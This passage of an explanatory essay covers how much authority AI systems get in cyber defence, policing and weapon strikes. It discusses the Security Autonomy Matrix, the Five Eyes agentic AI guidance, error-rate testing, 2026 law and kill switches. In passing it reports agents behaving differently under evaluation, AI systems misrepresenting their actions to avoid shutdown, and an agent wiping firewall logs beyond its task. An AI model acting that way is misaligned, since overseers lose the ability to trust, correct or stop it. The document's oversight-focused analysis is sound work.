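| Isolate a laptop | Yes, within minutes | One person | High if malware is spreading | The system, up to an hourly limit |
| Suspend an administrator | Yes, if another administrator is available | Every service that depends on the account | High | The system, briefly and for one account; a person beyond that |
| Block a national address range | The block, but not the business or calls lost meanwhile | Thousands to millions of people | Moderate, since narrower blocks are possible | A named manager, with an automatic end |
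| Detain a flagged person | No | The person, their family and often their contacts | Usually low | An officer with separate evidence, then a court |
| Strike a launcher | No | Everyone nearby, possibly two countries | Can be high, though interception buys time | A commander, and political leaders if it is across a border |

Administrator accounts are the hardest of the network cases because an attacker who controls one can create other accounts within minutes, but its real owner may be the person who knows how to reverse a suspension. If the software can suspend all three of a firm's administrators, an attacker can lock out everyone able to repair the system by making each account look stolen. The software can reasonably suspend one administrator for 30 minutes while it alerts another. It should have no authority over the last active administrator account or a sealed emergency account.

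A block on a national address range may also achieve little, because attackers can rent a computer in another country almost immediately. The system could instead block the hostile addresses it has seen and require an extra login check for the rest of the range while it waits for the manager.

The system may flag a case for an officer to review, but its score should not count as a reason to detain anyone, because even one night in a cell cannot be undone. Requiring evidence beyond the flag has little downside even in an emergency, since an officer who sees someone preparing an attack can act on that observation under ordinary law.

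A radar track can show where a missile came from but not whether families live beside the launcher. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A commander needs information from other sources to make those judgements. The launcher may move or fire again while the commander gathers it, and automatic interception is the best way to reduce the harm from this delay.

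### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Many organisations have never written such decisions down. In the 2026 AI Survey by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, 41% of organisations reported using generative AI for security work under a strict policy, while 39% reported using it informally with no policy. In August 2026, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser published the Security Autonomy Matrix, a template for recording these decisions. He describes it in a summary for SANS as a table with one row for each security workflow in which an AI system's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse.

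Each row has five fields besides the name of the workflow. The example comes from a sample row for isolating computers, with invented values.

| Field | What it records | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How independently the AI may take each kind of action | A person approves each isolation |
| Accountable person | Who answers for the AI's actions and renews its authority | Head of the security operations centre |
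| Gate | Where a person approves, overrides or reverses an action | An analyst approves; a senior responder approves any server or more than five workstations |
| Residual risk | The harm that could still happen, and the safeguard against it | The business may depend on the machine, so the help desk can release it within minutes |
| Re-evaluation trigger | Events that reopen the decision, and an expiry date | Two false isolations in a quarter count against more autonomy; an accurate quarter counts for it |

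Zeltser sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and sets the AI's level of autonomy separately for each. From lowest to highest, the levels are a person doing everything, the AI advising, the AI acting with approval, the AI acting within set limits, and the AI acting alone with later audits. An agent that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes by itself but need approval for every deletion. If it moves the emails to a recoverable quarantine instead, mistakes can be reversed, so it can handle routine removals alone.

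A change is a write if the agent can reverse it without a saved copy, and a deletion if it can't. Isolating a computer is a write, because the agent can reconnect it. Stopping a suspicious program is a deletion, because the contents of its memory are lost, and they may have been the only evidence of the attack. This test is useful, but it ignores how widely an action's effects spread. Isolating a laptop and disabling an administrator's account both count as writes, so whoever fills in the row has to use the gate to account for the difference.

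When a row expires, any authority to act without approval lapses until the accountable person renews it. This guards against forgotten permissions, but it can bring back the delays that automation was meant to remove. If authority to contain ransomware lapsed at midnight on a Friday, the system would have to wait for approvals all weekend. A team can avoid this by having rows expire on weekday mornings and sending reminders beforehand.

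The sample triggers also need to account for how many actions the system takes. Two false isolations are a 20% error rate among ten isolations but only 0.2% among 1,000, so a fixed count would be stricter on systems that act more often.

### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It tells organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. They want a person to approve system resets, data transfers out of the network and deletions of critical records, and they ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood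 and reversibility.

Taken literally, limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would rule out most security response, because even an agent that only reads alerts often sees private data. The agencies probably did not intend this, since the same document explains how to approve high-stakes actions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It described agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. Its recommendation to start with lower-risk uses and expand them as confidence grows is much closer to Zeltser's approach.

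The matrix is better at making a named person decide, and decide again later, while the agencies' guidance is stronger on making the software comply. The agencies want agents to prove their identity before every privileged action and to be unable to change their own permissions or write to their own logs. One of their scenarios shows why a company needs both approaches. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. Having to renew the permissions might have led someone to cut the access beforehand, but an expiry date would not have stopped that attacker.

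Written limits do little to restrain an agent that can ignore them. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the IT firm Dariel, told IT-Online that an agent will probably obey an instruction not to disable privileged accounts without approval. If the rule matters, he said, the agent shouldn't have that permission unless there is an approval step. He also wants business leaders to choose which processes can tolerate an immediate response, accepting that perhaps 1% or 2% of those actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse.

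None of this advice is backed by data showing that organisations that follow it have fewer incidents. Reasoning and accidents like those described earlier support it well enough to justify keeping a table, but a completed table is not proof of safety.

### What testing can justify

The observation mode described earlier for new response rules can also test a whole system. In this test, known as shadow operation, the system recommends responses to live data but does not act. Staff handle each case as usual and later compare the recommendation with what turned out to be true.

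Suppose the system makes no errors in 300 independent trials. If its true error rate were *e*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives an *e* of about 1%, so the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than that. After *n* trials without an error, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free trials. A single error in the original 300 trials would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

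Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on the action. At the costs used above, it means an average loss of $1 per laptop isolation but $12,000 per national block. A system that isolates 50 laptops a day could still isolate one by mistake every other day, which a help desk can manage.

The trials also have to match the authority they support. If 290 of the 300 concerned laptops and ten concerned administrators, a clean record on administrators is still consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. The same limit applies if all 300 alerts came from ten incidents, because alerts from one attack are not independent. In the sample row of the matrix, an accurate quarter is grounds for more autonomy, but if that quarter contained only 20 isolations, all without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 14%.

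Another problem with scoring the system against staff decisions is that the test misses errors they share. If an analyst and the system both dismiss a real attack, the test records an agreement. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the dismissed cases, as with suppressed alarms. A small live trial still has to follow, as it does for a new rule.

The 1% limit assumes that future cases will resemble the trials, but an adaptive attacker tries to make them differ. A system that fails on 0.5% of the ways to disguise an attack still has a 22% chance of passing 300 trials without an error. An attacker who buys a copy of the software and tries 1,000 disguises in private has a 99% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then use that disguise every time, so the error rate in those attacks is close to 100%, although the average across all cases hardly changes. More random trials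 would not fix this. Testers who are paid to defeat the system provide better evidence, because they search for failures as an attacker would. Their results indicate how much effort an attack takes rather than the system's error rate.

The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents based on language models may behave differently during evaluation, and that small changes in wording can alter test results. A new model version may also behave differently from the one that passed testing. Zeltser therefore treats a significant change of model as a reason to reopen the decision about the agent's authority to act.

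Testing can thus support automatic action where mistakes are frequent enough to count and mild enough to survive. It cannot support automatic launcher strikes, because nobody can run 3,000 realistic, independent trials of a war.

### The law in December 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed oversight duty. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the systems safely. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

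The high-risk list includes police tools that profile suspects or assess a person's risk of offending. It also includes safety components used to run digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating or electricity supplies. It does not name software that forecasts where crime will happen, and the Act's preamble says components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. Article 14 therefore will probably not cover most software that isolates laptops, suspends accounts or draws patrol maps.

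The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Since February 2025 the Act has banned using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. A 2016 directive on police data also forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, unless a law permits them and guarantees at least the right to human intervention.

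The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the launcher strike.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden attacks are exempt from that review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need.

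M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, sets rules for US federal civilian agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and offer people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using any system that did not comply, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum excludes national security systems and does not bind state or local police, who do most American policing.

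China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them, and refuse decisions made by automated means alone. But state bodies need not notify people when doing so would hinder official duties, so someone flagged by the police may never get to use those rights. China's rules on reporting cyber incidents are stricter. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had an hour to report a relatively serious incident, and most other network operators have had four. They must also send a report on causes and lessons within 30 days after the response ends.

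### The weapons talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments discuss them under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years on the subject. The expert group's earlier task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). The group adopted its final report on that work by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Under the new mandate, it will develop the instrument itself and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN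 sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting formal negotiations at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 states backed binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

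The new mandate is progress because governments will now argue over a text instead of a list of topics. But the states that oppose binding rules can refuse them again in 2028, as they did in November. Until then, a government that automates strikes on launchers must obey the existing law of war, which has no specific rule on how much of the decision a person must make.

### Where the rules stop

National security exemptions are the largest gap. The EU exemption depends on what a system is for, so the Act can apply to a search tool in a police station but not to the same tool in an intelligence service. Governments have an incentive to describe borderline work as national security. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that invoking national security does not by itself take a measure outside EU law, but people can challenge a measure only if they know about it.

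Governments have serious reasons for these exemptions. The AI Act's preamble points out that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and that international law is a better framework for military action. Publishing how a detector works would also help attackers evade it. A government may fear that rivals would sign a weapons treaty and then cheat, which would be hard to detect if a software update could turn a remotely operated drone into an autonomous one. However, the Los Angeles Times reports that activists believe the leading military powers want fewer restrictions on developing autonomous weapons.

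These arguments support keeping some details secret and letting specialised bodies do the supervising, but not removing independent supervision. An agency can hide its detection thresholds and still let an inspector with security clearance examine its errors, or publish the number of people it flagged and later cleared. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal offers limited redress while preserving secrecy. It hears complaints about secret surveillance from people who cannot prove that anyone watched them, but it holds some hearings in private, and a complainant who loses may never learn whether there was any surveillance.

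Contractors create a different problem, because the organisation accountable for a decision may not control the system that made it. A supplier may hold the logs, change the model without warning and be the only one able to switch it off. The AI Act's exemption for military and national security uses also covers private companies doing that work. A buyer can gain some control through a contract that guarantees its own copy of the logs, notice of every change to the model and the ability to cancel the system's credentials without the supplier's help.

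People with the strongest reason to complain about a police system often do not know they have one. Suppose a system wrongly flags 1,000 people, one in ten finds out, and one in five of those complains. The force receives 20 complaints and could report an error count 50 times too low. Telling people they were flagged, once secrecy is no longer necessary, would help. EU police data law also lets a data protection authority check a file on someone's behalf when the police refuse access, but the person must first suspect that the file exists. For people who suspect nothing, the best protection is an independent body that examines a random sample of flags without waiting for complaints.

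### Taking authority back

An organisation can withdraw authority only if it has an independent means of stopping the system. A button that sends the agent an instruction to stop works only if the agent obeys, and the Five Eyes agencies warn that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid being shut down. Cancelling the agent's credentials or closing its connection to the firewall from a separate system is safer. In air defence, the equivalent is a switch that prevents a launch whatever the targeting software recommends. The person who controls the stop should not have a bonus that depends on keeping the system running.

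Stopping the software does not undo what it has already done. If it has isolated 140 machines, they stay isolated, and queued orders may still run. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government bodies, therefore groups kill switches with rollback and a return to the last known safe state. Staff need a list of every action still in force so they can decide which to reverse, since releasing all the machines at once might also free an attacker.

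A drill shows how long it takes in practice to stop a system. If a faulty system makes 200 blocks an hour, and staff need 15 minutes to reach the responsible manager and five more to cancel the system's credentials, it will make about 67 more blocks before it stops. Attackers may try to trigger the stop to disable the defences, so the system should verify the identity of anyone who triggers it, and staff should be ready to take over when the system stops.

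Withdrawing the system's authority requires a working manual fallback. If the software stopped, the four analysts in the earlier example would leave 828 of each day's 1,020 alarms unexamined. They need to know beforehand which alarms to take first and which simple blocking rules can stay on. Skills also fade, so a team might work without the software for one day each quarter. If managers are afraid to allow even one such day, they have already lost much of their power to withdraw the system's authority.

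Logs should record what the system knew, which version was running, what it did, who approved it and what happened next. The agencies describe an update agent that is asked to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and does both because its permissions allow it. Storing logs where the agent cannot change them prevents this. Logs also have to be kept long enough for people to complain. The AI Act will require organisations using high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is too short for someone who discovers after a year that they lost a job because of a false flag.

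An expiry date on a system's authority to act is useful only if renewal requires fresh evidence. Otherwise, a manager can renew 40 grants in an afternoon without looking at their error records. To renew a grant, the accountable person should have to enter how often the system acted, how many of its actions staff reversed and how long the reversals took. Someone also needs to compare the recorded limits with the permissions in the software, because a system can keep acting after its grant expires if its credentials still work.

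Incident reports let other users learn from a failure before they repeat it. Tests had revealed Patriot's classification errors before 2003, for example, but the crews never heard about the problem. Reporting laws mostly apply only to serious harm, so a regulator may never hear about a response that wrongly locks out 50 people. Organisations should collect these smaller mistakes themselves, along with near misses that a reviewer caught, and share them with the supplier and its other customers.

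Withdrawal should also cover decisions already made. If a police force finds that a rule was flagging innocent people, switching it off protects only those it has not yet flagged. The force has to reopen the earlier cases, correct the records it shared with other agencies, tell the people affected where it safely can, and compensate those it harmed. It can do this only if the logs link each decision to the rule that produced it.
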